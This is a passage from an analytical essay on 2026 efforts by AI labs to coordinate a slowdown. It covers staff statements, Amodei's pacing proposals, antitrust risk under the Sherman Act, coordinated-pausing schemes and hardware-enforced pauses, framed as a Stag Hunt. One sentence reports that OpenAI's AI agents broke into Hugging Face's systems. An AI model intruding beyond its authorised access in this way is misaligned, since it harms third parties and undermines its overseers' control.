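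*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July, asked for that system. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is good evidence that people at rival labs know the others are worried too, but it is little evidence of whether any of them would go first.

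OpenAI stopped some of its model training that summer after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Like its pause in September, this was a response to its own security failure, not to a rival's restraint.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* came closer to a real first move. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). By November both companies had agreements with embedded assessors. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one lab moving and another following, though admitting assessors is a much smaller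 sacrifice than slowing down.

Most of the responses about slowing down itself were statements rather than actions. Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. Musk and Hassabis also backed a slowdown. These statements should raise a rival's estimate of how worried the three men are, but they don't commit any of them to slowing down.

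In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay in pretraining and the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that applying the longer wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delay would be about two weeks. Rivals have gained little so far by not matching these steps, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether any would match them.

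The same essay shows why Irving worries about ambiguity. In June, Anthropic expected to pause if others verifiably did. In November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two positions are compatible if the June promise applies only when China joins the pause. But a California competitor considering pausing first couldn't be sure that Anthropic would follow.

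The US government moved less than the labs did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September "because the Chinese won't pause". Anyone in a Stag Hunt who believed this claim about China's behaviour would race too. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends embedded evaluators across the industry. These measures make it easier to learn what others are doing but don't slow anyone down.

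### Antitrust law

American law may punish labs for agreeing to hold back. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Felstead warns that a pause could lead to years of lawsuits and triple damages, even if a court eventually allowed it.

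In the game, legal trouble from an agreement lowers R, the payoff from mutual restraint. At a 12% risk, a lab in the running example gets only 2 more from mutual restraint than from racing alone. If it expects legal trouble to lower R by more than 2, the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the form of the agreement. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. They resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal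 risk of each.

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | High |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | In between |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them to | Largely gone |

Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A lab that pauses first without consulting anyone avoids this problem, and so does a rival that independently decides to follow. Irving's trial pause may be legally riskier, because a public offer to continue the pause only if competitors join could look like an invitation to make a deal.

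The scheme also reduces the ambiguity that Irving describes. A failed test is a clearer signal to pause than a guess about a rival's plans, and it raises every developer's estimate of p at the same time. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify the danger thresholds or which models count as similar. Without those definitions, a developer that wanted to continue could argue that its model was different.

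### Protecting the incumbents' profits

Critics suspect that the leading labs would use a slowdown to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's idea of antitrust waivers because a few powerful labs in one country would set the rules for everyone. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the concern is reasonable. If a pause kept out new competitors and raised R from 0 to 3 for the labs taking part, the risk at which their race becomes a Stag Hunt would fall from 10% to 7%. Those labs would find restraint easier to keep, but at their customers' expense.

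Limiting the training of new models without limiting the sale of existing ones would remove some of that profit. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue notes that people could keep using today's chatbots during a pause in training, and labs could still compete on price and service. A legal requirement, or a narrow, conditional antitrust exemption, would also give outsiders a say in the rules. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption to address safety.

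The suspicion also affects how much labs can trust one another. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Rivals have less reason to expect restraint from a lab they see praising pacing in public and opposing audits in private.

### Labs outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American labs would leave out Chinese companies and others that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If one of these outsiders might overtake the labs that are holding back, R falls towards S. At a 12% risk, a 10% chance of being overtaken is enough to turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a 20% risk, the chance would have to be about 38%.

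The danger depends on how long the restraint lasts. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the American labs could slow down for a month without losing their lead. A commenter on the post compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, with an American model that had surpassed its score on a capability index six months earlier. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week trial pause is well short of that, but the slower development that Lifland thinks necessary would last many years. Alaga and Schuett's ban on publishing related research would help preserve the lead, since some outsiders learn from the leaders' work.

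For the longer problem, Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's trial pause applied to countries. It would mainly change China's belief about what the United States will do, so it could work only if China's leaders also see the race as a Stag Hunt.

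*Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a report that starts from that assumption, by a group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible if world leaders preferred one, provided they could be confident that others were pausing too or that any breach would be discovered in time. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and gradually replace the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. A government or company that wanted to break the agreement, or had never joined it, would then lack the hardware to race. That would lower T and make a rival's promise less important, but the pause would be much harder to reverse than a six-week trial.
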